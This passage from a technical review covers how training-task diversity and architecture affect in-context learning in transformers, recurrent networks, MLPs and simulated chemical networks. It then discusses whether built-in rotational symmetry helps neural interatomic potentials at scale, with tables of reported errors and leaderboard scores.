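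In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) proved a limit on this kind of generalisation for a linear attention layer. If the output depends only on the first input number in some training tasks and only on the second in the others, the trained layer can also solve a task whose output depends on both, but not one whose output depends on a third number. In general, the layer can solve a new task only if it is a combination of directions in the training tasks. Vectors from even a narrow cap on a sphere can be combined to give any direction, so this result alone does not explain why Goddard and colleagues' transformers needed such wide caps.

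The same theory shows that mixing two families of tasks can speed up training, but only if the families share some directions and not others. The shared directions get more signal, so the layer learns them first and then learns the rest quickly. At best this cuts the main part of the training time by about 17%. The calculation assumes a particular relationship between the speeds at which the layer learns the two kinds of direction, but Kwon and colleagues saw faster learning in GPT-2-style transformers too. Kirsch and colleagues had found that adding tasks lengthened the plateau, but the tasks they added were unrelated random scramblings.

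### A shortcut through position

Variety in the training data can also determine whether a network learns to use the content of its context at all. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a sequence has three filler tokens, a trigger, an answer, three more fillers and the trigger again. The network must then repeat the answer, which an induction head can do wherever the first trigger appears. But if there are always three fillers, the answer is always at position 5, and the network can copy whatever is there, a shortcut that fails if the first trigger moves.

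They proved which solution a one-layer transformer learns when the number of fillers $\ell$ varies between sequences but is the same before each trigger. If a fraction $q_\ell$ of the sequences have $\ell$ fillers, the outcome depends on the ratio

$$R = \frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}$$

Each value of $\ell$ strengthens a different positional link, so the shortcut is only as strong as the largest single term. Every sequence strengthens the same induction head, so its strength is the sum of all the terms. The ratio of the largest term to the sum, $R$, is 1 when there are always three fillers, 0.27 when there are three to eight, equally often, and 0.20 when there are 13 to 18. The induction head wins when $R$ is below a threshold proportional to one over the number of different trigger tokens, because each trigger gets only a share of the signal.

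The proof covers one large gradient step on each of two weight matrices, and the network is given the identity of the previous token rather than having to learn it. Kawata and colleagues found the same change from shortcut to induction head in a three-layer transformer with ordinary training, though it was more gradual. The only task here is copying, so the layout of the sequences has to vary instead.

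### From toy tasks to language models

None of these thresholds shows how many tasks a language model needs. In the experiments, a task is a matrix or a list of numbers, and each one appears equally often. There is no agreed way to divide a large body of text into tasks and count them, as Raventós and colleagues acknowledge. Translating French recipes and French contracts could count as one task or two. Some tasks are also far more common in text than others, and Chan and colleagues' results on skewed frequencies suggest that this could let a model memorise the common ones and still learn the rare ones from context.

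The results suggest testing whether in-context learning in language models gets worse when more training text is added without new kinds of task. In the regression experiments, adding data without new tasks did make it worse when the number of distinct tasks was below the threshold. Larger networks also memorised more readily in those experiments, so a bigger language model might need more varied text. But larger language models usually train on more text, which probably contains more kinds of task, so it is hard to separate the effects of model size and task variety without controlling the corpus.

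It is also difficult to tell whether a language model that solves a task from a few examples has learned the task or recognised it. A model can look like a general learner on a benchmark if its training text contained the benchmark's tasks many times. Gibson and colleagues could distinguish learning from recognition because they knew every chain in the training set. *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (2025) notes that the overlap between training and test data is hard to measure for language models. Evidence on unfamiliar tasks is mixed. Kwon and colleagues cite work on regression in which in-context learning coped well with changed conditions, and work on language in which it generally succeeded only on data like the training data.

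## 2023 to 2026: in-context learning without attention

In principle, a network can learn in context without attention. In Raventós and colleagues' regression task, the best predictions on new tasks come from ridge regression, a fixed formula applied to the examples and the query. A large enough MLP or recurrent network can approximate that formula. Yet Chan and colleagues found in 2022 that none of their recurrent networks learned in context from data that taught a transformer to do so. Later experiments suggest that networks without attention can learn the skill, but that attention usually lets a network learn it from less data, with fewer weights and more reliably across training runs.

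### Thirteen architectures on the same tasks

Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023), in *Is attention required for ICL?*, trained 13 architectures from scratch. Three were recurrent networks (a simple one, an LSTM and its lighter relative, the GRU), two were convolutional and two were transformers. The other six were newer designs meant to handle long inputs with less computation than standard attention, such as Mamba, which carries a fixed-size summary from token to token, and RetNet, which uses attention without the softmax and can therefore also run as a recurrent network. The researchers also trained larger versions of the smaller designs, with about 500,000 weights, close to the size of the largest design.

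The networks had to recall which symbols were paired, do linear regression, or sort points into clusters. Every prompt posed a new problem, so memorising could not help. Training prompts had up to 32 examples and test prompts up to 1,024. All 13 architectures learned the easiest version of each task.

On harder versions, the ranking of the architectures depended on the number of examples. The table shows the squared error of each architecture's best run on regression with 20 unknown numbers.

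| Architecture | 7 examples | 31 examples | 127 examples | 1,023 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (Llama 2 design) | 12.94 | 0.01 | 18.69 | 20.40 |
| Mamba | 12.94 | 0.03 | 26.73 | 41.25 |
| RetNet | 12.95 | 0.02 | 1.65 | 1.77 |
| GRU | 14.10 | 4.94 | 1.61 | 6.78 |
| LSTM | 14.08 | 4.39 | 2.25 | 9.80 |
| Simple recurrent network | 14.94 | 8.08 | 6.28 | 6.17 |

Always answering zero gives an error of about 20. Seven examples determine only seven of the 20 unknowns, so the best possible error is about 13, and every network in the table came close to that. With 31 examples, the transformer, Mamba and RetNet solved the problem almost exactly. With 127, four times as many as in training, the transformer did almost as badly as always answering zero, and the GRU had the lowest error.

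Position signals caused part of the transformers' trouble. Removing them helped transformers handle long prompts on these tasks, where the order of the examples carries no information. But on ordinary text, where order matters, removing them gave the worst loss of all the options tried.

Recurrent networks look better when judged by their best runs than by their average runs. On the recall task with 40 symbols, at the longest prompts used in training, the best LSTM run scored 74% and the average run 16%. The Llama 2 design's best and average scores were both 80%.

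Lee and colleagues also trained versions with about 33 million weights on simple children's stories. The transformers and Mamba gained the most from reading further into a story. The LSTM and one convolutional network had similar overall loss, but the LSTM gained much more from context, so overall loss can hide a difference in in-context learning. In a last test, the prompt contained sentences about a girl, each followed by whether she was happy or sad. When the researchers swapped "happy" and "sad" throughout the prompt, most architectures, including the transformers, failed to follow the new rule. Only Hyena, a convolutional design, improved steadily with more examples.

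### MLPs that read the whole prompt

Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, gave an MLP the whole prompt as one list of numbers. Eight regression examples and a query made a list of 81 numbers. They compared the MLP with a transformer and a simplified MLP-Mixer, matching total training compute rather than the number of weights, and generated new prompts without limit.

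With enough compute, the MLP, the Mixer and the transformer all came close to ridge regression, though the transformer did somewhat better on small compute budgets. The MLP failed completely when the prompt had more than 26 examples, while the Mixer, which applies the same weights to every example, stayed near the lowest possible error. On a classification task, the MLP did not fail this way with longer prompts. When training used a fixed pool of tasks, the MLP needed a larger pool than the transformer to learn in context instead of memorising.

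The MLP beat the transformer on three puzzles adapted from psychology. In one, the network sees five points on a circle and must say which is closest to a sixth. The MLP learned this with less compute and still worked when the circle changed size, whereas the transformer's accuracy soon fell. In the other two, the network must find the odd point out. An MLP that received only the dot products between points, a strong prior, was the most efficient on the first two puzzles. It failed on the third, in which the odd point lies off a line through the others, until the researchers added two more layers.

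An MLP does less arithmetic per prompt than a transformer, so matching their compute lets the MLP train on more prompts. On regression, the MLPs trained for up to 2,048,000 batches of 128 prompts (about 262 million prompts) and the transformers for up to 600,000 batches (about 77 million). On classification, the MLPs' limit was eight times the transformers'. These experiments therefore support the compute claim that people take from Sutton's essay, but only on toy problems where examples are unlimited. They don't show how the two architectures compare when examples are scarce, where Tong and Pehlevan expect transformers to dominate. The puzzles are stronger evidence for the MLP, since both networks had the same limit of 8,000 batches.

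### Learning a small language from a few strings

*In-Context Language Learning* trained ten architectures on limited data, between 150 and 40,000 prompts. Each prompt contained 10 to 20 strings generated by a random machine whose 4 to 12 internal states determine which symbols may come next. The networks had to predict each next symbol and were tested on machines they had never seen.

Transformers were well ahead of every other architecture across a range of training-set sizes. Most of the others needed a great deal of data to do better than a simple program that takes the last one or two symbols and counts what followed them earlier in the prompt. On the easier task of recalling paired symbols, all but one of the architectures succeeded with 5,000 prompts, so an easy task can fail to show a large difference between architectures.

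The transformers had developed a longer version of the induction head. If the text so far ends in "nh", this head finds earlier occurrences of "nh" and attends to the symbols that came next. The researchers built the same look-up into RetNet and GLA, another recurrent form of attention without the softmax. The added layers match the last one, two or three symbols exactly, and the model learns only how to use what they retrieve. The table shows how often models trained on 2,500 prompts predicted a symbol the language allows.

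| Network | No added layers | Match one symbol | Match one and two | Match one, two and three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetNet | 80.0% | 81.4% | 92.5% | 94.0% |
| GLA | 52.6% | 81.9% | 92.9% | 94.6% |
| Transformer | 92.6% | – | – | – |

The recurrent networks had mainly lacked a way to look up matches earlier in the prompt, and adding hard-wired layers that do this made up the difference. Those layers are a rigid form of attention, though, so the experiment does not show that a network can do without looking back at its prompt.

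The transformer had a large lead on small formal languages, but it did worse than GLA on English text. Among models of equal size trained on 7 billion tokens without the added layers, GLA had a perplexity of 15.65, RetNet 16.55 and the transformer 16.96. The added layers improved the transformer the most, but it still did worse than GLA with the same layers.

### A simulated mixture of chemicals

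In *In-context learning emerges in chemical reaction networks without attention* (2026), Floyd, Lopez Rios and colleagues simulated a mixture of chemicals that convert into one another. The prompt consists of a few vectors and a query that is an exact copy of one of them, and the system must identify which one. Each reaction runs at a rate set by a weighted sum of all the numbers in the prompt. The mixture settles into a steady state, and a weighted sum of the final concentrations gives the answer. The weights were trained by gradient descent. A mixture of five chemicals with about 800 weights, reading four vectors of eight numbers each, answered correctly almost every time on vectors from classes it had not seen in training.

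The mixture responds to all the values in the prompt together, rather than comparing the query with one vector at a time. Suppose the prompt is two numbers and a query that equals one of them, and the three values are plotted as a point in space. Every prompt in which the query equals the first number lies on one plane, and every prompt in which it equals the second lies on another. Training arranges the weights so that points on the first plane raise the level of one chemical and points on the second raise the level of another. The planes cross, dividing each other in half, and the weights have to cover all four halves. Two chemicals could cover only two halves, and accuracy stayed near 50%, the same as guessing, but three chemicals were enough.

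This method becomes expensive as the prompt grows. Floyd and colleagues estimate that it needs about

$$2N(N+1)D$$

weights for $N$ vectors of $D$ numbers each, and roughly as many chemicals as there are vectors. With $D = 4$, that is 160 weights for 4 vectors and 8,448 for 32. An attention head can compare vectors of this size with two 4-by-4 matrices, or 32 weights, however long the prompt is. Some mixtures in which the chemicals compete for a shared resource managed with fewer weights than the formula requires, by giving one answer as a default.

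The mixture also depended on varied training data, as transformers do. When trained on few classes with little variation within each, it memorised those classes and failed on new ones. Its accuracy on held-out examples of the training classes stayed fairly high, so an ordinary validation test would not have detected the failure.

### When the examples are not independent

In most of these regression tests, each example is drawn independently of the others. In real sequences, such as hourly temperatures, neighbouring examples resemble each other. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, worked out what this does to softmax-free linear attention. If the query is unrelated to the examples, then $\ell$ correlated examples are worth only

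$$\ell_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1+\rho}{k_2+\rho}\,\ell$$

independent ones. Here $\rho$ is the noise variance, and $k_2$ is 1 for independent examples and rises with the correlation between them. With $\rho = 0.01$ and $k_2 = 4$, 100 examples are worth about 25. The formula holds when the correlations are short compared with the prompt.

If the query also resembles the examples just before it, a network can use that resemblance to reduce its error. The error fell modestly for linear attention and much more for softmax attention. Letey and colleagues suggest that softmax attention can concentrate on the most informative examples, whereas linear attention compresses them all into summary statistics. They did not test networks without any attention. But RetNet and GLA are based on linear attention, so tests with independent examples may make such designs seem closer in performance to transformers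 than they would be on real sequences.

### Why the recurrent networks failed in 2022

Lee and colleagues repeated Chan and colleagues' Omniglot experiment with all 13 architectures. The recurrent networks still failed on average, but some of their best runs succeeded. With mostly bursty prompts, the best GRU reached 82% accuracy on new characters after 30,000 training steps, then fell to 57%, near chance, by step 100,000. The best Llama 2 design reached 95%. Lee and colleagues attribute the recurrent networks' successes to luck in their search over training settings.

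Much of the difference between these failures and the successes on regression comes from the task, because a network could memorise the labels in the Omniglot data. RetNet matched the transformers on regression, where memorising was impossible, but it learned to use the prompt in only 2 of its 108 Omniglot runs. All 108 runs reached near-perfect training accuracy, so the other 106 had memorised the labels. An architecture that is able to learn in context can still rarely do so when it can memorise instead.

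The way a network receives its input also affects what it can learn. Tong and Pehlevan's MLP receives the whole prompt at once, so it does not have to compress the prompt into a fixed-size summary as a recurrent network does, but it needs separate weights for every position. In another of their examples, changing only the input coding changed the outcome. An earlier proof had shown that an MLP cannot learn to tell whether two symbols are the same if those symbols were absent from its training data. The proof assumed that each symbol has its own input slot, which leaves the network no way to tell one unseen symbol from another. When Tong and Pehlevan instead converted each symbol to a list of random numbers, an MLP trained on half of about 4,000 symbols was almost always right on the other half.

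Size is a poor explanation, because Lee and colleagues' recurrent networks were no larger than the 12-layer LSTM that had failed in 2022. Training length may have contributed, because Chan and colleagues trained for 500,000 steps. If in-context learning in recurrent networks is as short-lived as it was in the best GRU run, a measurement late in training would miss it.

### What a fair test would hold fixed

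Architectures use data, compute and weights in different proportions, so no comparison can equalise all three at once. A fair test would plot error against the number of training prompts and, separately, against compute, with the same pool of distinct tasks for every network. It would also test every architecture with the same set of input codings. Tong and Pehlevan found that a transformer did far worse than an MLP on ordinary regression when each input number was a separate token, but about as well when all 64 formed one token.

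Every architecture should also get the same number of tuning runs, with the average result reported as well as the best. Some test prompts should be longer than any in training, and some tasks should allow memorising while others rule it out. Researchers should measure in-context learning throughout training, because it can appear and then fade. *In-Context Language Learning* comes closest to this kind of comparison on data, since it varied the number of training prompts for all ten architectures. The transformers' lead there is the best evidence that attention reduces the number of examples needed, although it comes from one family of artificial languages.

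## 2021 to 2026: building symmetry into models of molecules

For language and photographs, nobody knows exactly which built-in assumptions are correct. For molecules, physics settles one of them: an isolated molecule has the same energy whichever way it points, and the force on each atom turns with the molecule. If $X$ holds the positions of the atoms and $R$ is a rotation,

$$E(RX) = E(X), \qquad F_i(RX) = R\,F_i(X)$$

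so the energy is invariant and the forces are equivariant. Suppose two atoms on the x-axis repel each other, with a force of (2, 0, 0) on the right-hand one. If the pair turns by 90 degrees about the z-axis, that force becomes (0, 2, 0) and the energy stays the same. A network that reads raw coordinates receives two different lists of numbers and has to learn from examples that they describe the same situation.

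Chemists want such networks because the usual reference method, density functional theory, needs computation that grows roughly as the cube of the number of atoms. A network trained on its results, called an interatomic potential, can estimate the energy and forces in a fraction of a second. A simulation uses the forces to move every atom a tiny step, over and over.

Molecules have other symmetries too. Moving a whole molecule or swapping the labels of two identical atoms doesn't change its properties. These symmetries are easy to build in, because a network can use positions relative to the molecule's centre or to neighbouring atoms, and attention ignores the order of its inputs. Researchers mostly argue about rotation, which is harder to build in.

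### How a network can respect rotation

One way to build rotational symmetry into a model is to use only quantities that rotation doesn't change, such as the distances between atoms and the angles between bonds. Another is to give each atom vectors as well as ordinary numbers, and to combine them only in ways that keep the vectors rotating with the molecule, such as adding two vectors or scaling one by an amount that depends on a distance.

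The most elaborate networks extend this idea to higher-order features. A feature of order $\ell$ has $2\ell+1$ components, so an ordinary number (order 0) has one and an arrow (order 1) has three. Higher orders record how things vary with direction in finer detail. A network that uses orders 0 to 4 stores 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 + 9 = 25 numbers where an ordinary network stores one, and it needs special multiplication rules to keep them consistent under rotation.

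The alternative is data augmentation with randomly turned copies of each molecule.

### AlphaFold adds the symmetry, then drops it

AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind published in 2021, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. The part of the network that produces the shape gives each amino acid its own local set of axes. To work out how much one amino acid should attend to another, it places a few points relative to each set of axes and measures the distances between them. Rotating the protein does not change those distances, so the attention weights stay the same too. The network then moves each amino acid by an amount measured along its own axes, so the predicted shape turns with the input.

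AlphaFold 3 (2024), by Josh Abramson and colleagues, also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules, but has no such built-in symmetry. Its last stage is a diffusion model, which learns to recover the atoms' positions after random noise has displaced them. This model works on raw coordinates and trains on randomly rotated and shifted copies of each structure. *Swallowing the Bitter Pill* (2023), by Yuyang Wang and colleagues, whose title alludes to Sutton's essay, takes the same approach to a smaller problem, predicting the shapes a molecule can take from its atoms and bonds.

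These successes showed that a model of molecules can work without built-in rotational symmetry. They are weaker evidence that leaving it out does no harm, because AlphaFold 3 changed much else at the same time. Predicting shapes is also a forgiving test, since a correct shape counts whichever way it faces. Simulation is less forgiving. A force that points slightly the wrong way pushes an atom off course, and the next step starts from that wrong position.

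### Colliding objects: a constant advantage

The two decisions prompted Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues to run a controlled comparison in *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (2024). They needed a task with an exact symmetry and practically unlimited data, so they chose colliding solid objects instead of molecules. A physics simulator produced 400,000 scenes in which 3 to 10 objects fall and hit each other. The network takes as input the positions of the triangular patches that make up the objects' surfaces, about 5,500 per scene, at two successive moments and predicts their positions at the next. Rotating the whole scene, including the direction of gravity, rotates the correct answer in the same way.

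They compared a standard transformer with an equivariant one, the Geometric Algebra Transformer, which stores positions, directions and rotations in arrays of 16 numbers and uses only operations that respect rotations, shifts and reflections. The two networks are otherwise mostly alike. Both use the same kind of attention, treat the patches as an unordered set and force each object to move as a rigid whole. This makes the experiment a fairly clean test of symmetry, although both networks have a good deal of other knowledge built in.

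The first test fixed the training compute at $10^{18}$ operations and varied the number of distinct patches from 2 million (a few hundred moments of simulation) to 200 billion. With little data, the plain transformer did much worse than the equivariant one. With augmentation, which adds randomly transformed copies of the training data, it did about as well, as long as it went through the data thousands of times. When every example was new, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant transformer was still ahead.

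The second test kept the data practically unlimited and varied the compute $C$ from $10^{16}$ to $10^{19}$ operations. The best achievable errors followed

$$L_{\text{plain}} = 1.03\,C^{-0.268}, \qquad L_{\text{equivariant}} = 0.14\,C^{-0.236}$$

By these formulas, the plain transformer's error is 2.3 times the other model's at the smallest budget and 1.8 times at the largest. The uncertainty ranges of the two exponents overlap, so the curves may well be parallel. If extrapolated, the curves would cross near $10^{27}$ operations, but that is 100 million times the largest budget tested, and a tiny error in either exponent would move the crossing enormously or remove it.

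With an exponent of 0.268, the plain transformer needs about 13 times as much compute to halve its error. However, Brehmer and colleagues estimated compute by counting operations with a formula and did not compare running times. In their experiments, training times for two models with the same count could differ by as much as a factor of ten, and the equivariant code was among the slower. Measured by training time on their hardware and software, much of the equivariant model's advantage could have disappeared.

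The best use of extra compute also differed between the two transformers. More of it should go to additional training examples for the plain one, and to a larger network for the equivariant one. Brehmer and colleagues suggest that this may be because free fall is easy to express in the equivariant network's 16-number objects, so a small model does well at first, while detecting collisions precisely takes more weights.

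### Thirty-four million molecules: a growing advantage

With real molecules, the gap between networks with and without built-in rotational symmetry widened. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained four kinds of network on 34 million neutral molecules from Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25), a large public collection with computed energies and forces. Each network went through the data once, so dataset size is measured by the number of training atoms, up to 920 million.

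All four are message-passing networks, a kind of graph neural network, with links between atoms that lie within a fixed distance of each other. The first, the unconstrained network, feeds the relative positions of neighbours into an ordinary MLP, so it has no built-in rotation symmetry. EGNN carries arrows. GemNet-OC uses distances and angles among up to four atoms, and eSEN uses higher-order features. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh fitted the error as a sum of two falling terms, one for the number of weights $N$ and one for the number of training atoms $D$:

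$$L(N,D) = A\,N^{-\alpha} + B\,D^{-\beta}$$

The error floor was about zero for every network, so the comparison depends mostly on the exponents. The table gives the data exponent $\beta$, the factor by which data must grow to halve the error when data is the limit ($2^{1/\beta}$), and the exponent for compute when model size and data grow together in the best proportion.

| Network | Data exponent | Data needed to halve the error | Compute exponent |
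|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.31 | 9.4 times | 0.142 |
| EGNN (arrows) | 0.39 | 5.9 times | 0.173 |
| GemNet-OC (distances and angles) | 0.50 | 4 times | 0.255 |
| eSEN (higher-order features) | 0.75 | 2.5 times | 0.403 |

These are not the parallel curves of the collision experiment. The network that is ahead also improves faster. With compute $C$ in PFLOPs ($10^{15}$ operations), the fitted errors are $0.928\,C^{-0.142}$ for the unconstrained network and $0.703\,C^{-0.403}$ for eSEN. Setting them equal gives

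$$C^{0.261} = \frac{0.703}{0.928} = 0.758, \qquad C \approx 0.35$$

| Compute (PFLOPs) | Unconstrained | eSEN | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 8.0 |

In these fits, the unconstrained network is better below 0.35 PFLOPs, the reverse of the usual pattern in which built-in structure helps early and loses later, but the crossing is probably an extrapolation. The compute for a run is about $3\kappa ND$, where $\kappa$ is the number of operations per weight per atom in one forward pass. For the unconstrained network $\kappa$ is about 2, so full runs took from 1.2 PFLOPs for the smallest model, with 222,000 weights, to 436 for the largest, with 79 million. The fits also include measurements taken partway through each run, so 0.35 lies near the bottom of that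 network's range. For eSEN, the fitted constants imply a $\kappa$ of very roughly 80, which would put its smallest full run at about 100 PFLOPs and its earliest usable measurements at about 1, above the crossing. The 4.4-fold difference at 100 PFLOPs is therefore better supported than the crossing. The last row of the table slightly exceeds the compute used to train either network.

Counting operations again understates how much GPU time the equivariant networks need, because they use GPUs less efficiently. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh therefore trained every model on the same type of GPU and also fitted the curves against GPU-hours. The networks with more built-in geometry still improved faster.

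### Is symmetry the reason?

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that models should not have to learn symmetries from data, especially at scale. Several of their own results suggest that factors other than rotation symmetry also matter.

Elesedy and Zaidi's result implies that averaging a trained network's predictions over rotated copies of each input removes the squared error that comes from breaking the symmetry. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh did this for the unconstrained network with up to 32 rotations. The gain was small and soon levelled off, and the scaling exponent for model size did not change. So the network's failure to treat rotated molecules alike probably caused only a small part of its error.

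Among versions of eSEN whose features went up to order 2, 3 or 4, those with higher orders had better compute exponents, although all of them respect rotation. The difference must come from the finer description of directions, which an equivariant architecture makes possible but does not guarantee.

Theory also predicts that symmetry improves the data exponent, but by much less than was measured. In Tahmasebi and Jegelka's formula for kernel regression, a continuous symmetry does this by removing dimensions from the problem. The molecules here have 27 atoms on average, hence 81 coordinates, and rotation removes 3 of them. With a smoothness of 2, the exponent would rise from 0.047 to 0.049, about 4%, while the measured exponents differ by a factor of 2.4. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also point out that the rotation group has a small dimension, and they call for a theory that explains the gap.

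The unconstrained baseline may also be weak. It has only 5 layers, compared with 12 for eSEN, because adding layers while holding its size at a million weights made it worse.

Teaching the network the symmetry, through either a symmetry loss or data augmentation, did not close the gap. The symmetry loss, which evaluates five rotated copies along with every molecule, slightly improved the data exponent but used six times the compute and left the compute exponent unchanged. Augmentation was tested on a small dataset. When trained for 100 passes on 1% of the molecules, the unconstrained network overfitted. Random rotations stopped the overfitting and restored the slope the network had on fresh data, which was still much shallower than eSEN's. In this experiment augmentation made up for missing data, as it had with the colliding objects, but it did not make the network learn faster from each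 unit of compute.

### A transformer with no geometry at all

Kreiman, Bai and colleagues removed more structure in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors* (2025, revised 2026). Their model uses the Llama 2 architecture and takes atom types, raw coordinates, and the molecule's charge and spin as input. It has no neighbour list, distance cut-off or built-in rotation symmetry.

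Training had two stages. In the first, the network received each molecule as a sequence of tokens for positions, forces and energy, along with the exact values, and learned to predict the next token. In the second, it learned to output energies and forces as continuous numbers. Both stages used random rotations of the molecules. The training data were a 4-million-molecule subset of OMol25 that includes metal complexes, electrolytes and fragments of biological molecules.

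The transformer learned something like the locality that graph networks have built in. The attention between two atoms falls with their distance $r$, roughly as $1/r^2$ in the early layers, like an electrostatic force, and roughly as $1/r$ in later layers, like an electrostatic energy. In the early layers, most of the drop occurs within 6 to 12 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), about the cut-off distance used in graph networks. In the later layers, the range also adapts, and atoms far from their neighbours attend over longer distances.

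Attention weights are only an indirect sign of how a network computes, so Kreiman and colleagues tested a case where they knew the right answer. They gave real molecular shapes an invented energy, the sum of $1/r^{a}$ over all pairs of atoms, where $r$ is the distance between the atoms and $a$ is 1, 2 or 4. The exponent in the trained network's attention closely tracked $a$. Its value was well off with small models and little data, and it came closer as both grew but stayed slightly too low.

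They then trained a transformer with a billion weights on the same data as a small eSEN, using about the same number of operations. The errors below are for molecules whose compositions were not in the training set, with energies in thousandths of an electronvolt (meV).

| | eSEN, small | Plain transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 6 million | 1 billion |
| Training operations | about $10^{20}$ | $8.5 \times 10^{19}$ |
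| Energy error (meV) | 129.77 | 117.99 |
| Force error (meV per ångström) | 13.01 | 18.35 |
| Time for one pass, 100 atoms (ms) | 26.3 | 17.2 |

The transformer's energy error is 9% lower and its force error 41% higher. It is also faster, despite having over 150 times as many weights, because chips and software have been optimised for its operations for years. Its force predictions follow rotation symmetry closely but not exactly. When a molecule was rotated, the predicted forces had an average cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original forces rotated the same way. A cosine of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees.

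The forces matter most for simulation, so the 41% is a real weakness. In simulations of ten molecules, a small sample, the transformer nevertheless reproduced the distribution of distances between atoms better than the small eSEN did, with a larger equivariant model as the reference. However, the transformer made almost no use of spin, which Kreiman and colleagues attribute to the rarity of high-spin molecules in the data. How well a learned prior works depends on which molecules the training data cover, while a built-in symmetry holds even for molecules unlike any in the training set.

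### Teaching the symmetry to a transformer

Other groups looked for a middle way. Ahmed Elhag, who had worked on *Swallowing the Bitter Pill*, led one such effort. Elhag, Raja and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials Without Explicit Equivariance*, trained a transformer called TransIP with an extra objective. Let $f(m)$ be the network's internal representation of a molecule $m$, and $g$ a random rotation. A second small network $T$ receives the rotation and $f(m)$ and has to predict the representation of the turned molecule. Training minimises

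$$\|f(g\,m) - T(g, f(m))\|^2$$

together with the energy and force errors. This pushes the network towards representations that change in a predictable way when the molecule turns, without restricting what it can compute.

With a million training molecules and five passes through them, the extra objective cut the force error to 255 meV per ångström, against 600 for the same transformer with augmentation alone. On 4 million molecules the difference grew with model size:

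| Weights | Augmentation only | Extra objective |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 180 | 147 |
| 85 million | 368 | 74 |
| 302 million | 485 | 58 |

With augmentation alone, larger transformers did worse. But they trained for only five passes, and the billion-weight transformer reached 18 with augmentation after pre-training and 60 passes of fine-tuning. Augmentation also needed many passes to help in the collision experiment, so the extra objective may mostly save training time.

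After 80 passes through the training data, the largest TransIP reached a force error of 14.70, close to the small eSEN's 13.01, with a lower energy error per atom (1.60 meV against 2.19). It processed about 25,000 atoms a second, against 15,000 for eSEN. These long runs also gave the network the distances between atoms, which rotation doesn't change, so some of the geometry was built in. A version of eSEN that derives its forces from the energy had a lower force error of 11.10. A medium-sized eSEN reached 6.78, though it may have had more training data.

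*Platonic Transformers* (Islam, Anand and colleagues, 2026) builds in only part of the symmetry, the 12 rotations that map a tetrahedron onto itself. The transformer's attention heads are split into 12 groups that share weights, and each group processes the molecule from a viewpoint matching one of the rotations. Turning the molecule by one of these rotations only changes which group handles which view, so the network is exactly equivariant to those 12 and has to learn the rest. The weight sharing cuts the number of weights in a layer twelvefold but leaves the number of operations the same as in an ordinary transformer. Islam and colleagues report competitive accuracy on OMol25 and other benchmarks.

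### Why the studies disagree

The gap between plain and symmetric networks stayed constant in the collision experiment, widened in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's experiment, and nearly vanished on some measures in Kreiman and colleagues'. Extrapolating the two fits from the worked example to 85,000 PFLOPs, the compute of the billion-weight transformer, gives an error for the unconstrained network about 25 times eSEN's. The transformer's measured error was 0.9 times eSEN's for energy and 1.4 times for forces.

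The prediction was never reliable, because it extrapolates by a factor of a hundred or more. But the biggest difference is that "no built-in symmetry" describes two different kinds of network. The unconstrained network that scaled poorly passes messages between neighbours. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried a plain transformer on raw coordinates, but its learning curves flattened almost immediately. They called it unstable and left it out of the scaling study.

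Kreiman and colleagues got a transformer to work with a very different training procedure, which included the token-prediction stage, about 70 total passes through the data, and batches of 1,024 to 2,048 molecules. The message-passing networks had mostly used a single pass and batches of 64. Fine-tuning the transformer still sometimes became unstable, and they restarted it at half the learning rate. A study of single-pass training on one GPU could easily miss a method that needs this much training and tuning to work well. Similarly, Dosovitskiy and colleagues' Vision Transformer looked weaker on ImageNet until other teams found better ways to train it.

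The kind of molecule explains little of the difference in results. When Ngo and Ravanbakhsh repeated their comparison on the diverse 4-million-molecule portion of OMol25, eSEN still improved much faster than the unconstrained network.

The choice between measuring compute in operations and in GPU time also matters, but it doesn't explain everything, because the gap widened in GPU-hours too. The effect of this choice is clearest for transformers, which run close to a chip's maximum speed.

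None of these studies compares learning curves for a well-trained plain transformer and eSEN on the same molecules over several orders of magnitude of compute. Kreiman and colleagues found that their transformer's loss kept falling as a power of its size up to a billion weights, but they compared it with eSEN at only one compute budget, which can't show whether the gap between the models closes as compute grows. The eSEN they used was also small, with 6 million weights, and there is no evidence that this was the best size for $10^{20}$ operations.

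### The leaderboards in 2026

The strongest published results on crystals in spring 2026 came from models with built-in symmetry and from models without it. *EquiformerV3* (Liao, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) describes an equivariant transformer that passes information between neighbouring atoms and uses features of order up to 4 or 6. Part of the improvement over its predecessor came from programming alone. Merging redundant steps and compiling the code made training 1.75 times faster with no change in accuracy, so at least some of the slowness of equivariant networks is due to immature software. The model also multiplies higher-order features more efficiently, by evaluating them at points on a sphere and multiplying the values there. This reduces the growth in computation from the sixth power of the highest order to the fourth.

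Matbench Discovery, a public leaderboard, ranks models by how well they find stable crystals and predict the crystals' exact structure and heat conduction. The table shows some of the models trained on large datasets, as Liao and colleagues listed them in April 2026. A higher combined score is better.

| Model | Rotation built in | Forces derived from energy | Combined score | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
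| EquiformerV3 | yes | yes | 0.902 | 5,700 |
| PET-OAM-XL | no | yes | 0.898 | 20,500 |
| UMA-M-1.1 | yes | yes | 0.889 | over 129,000 |
| Orb v3 | no | yes | 0.860 | – |
| EquiformerV2 | yes | no | 0.558 | – |
| Orb v2 | no | no | 0.528 | – |

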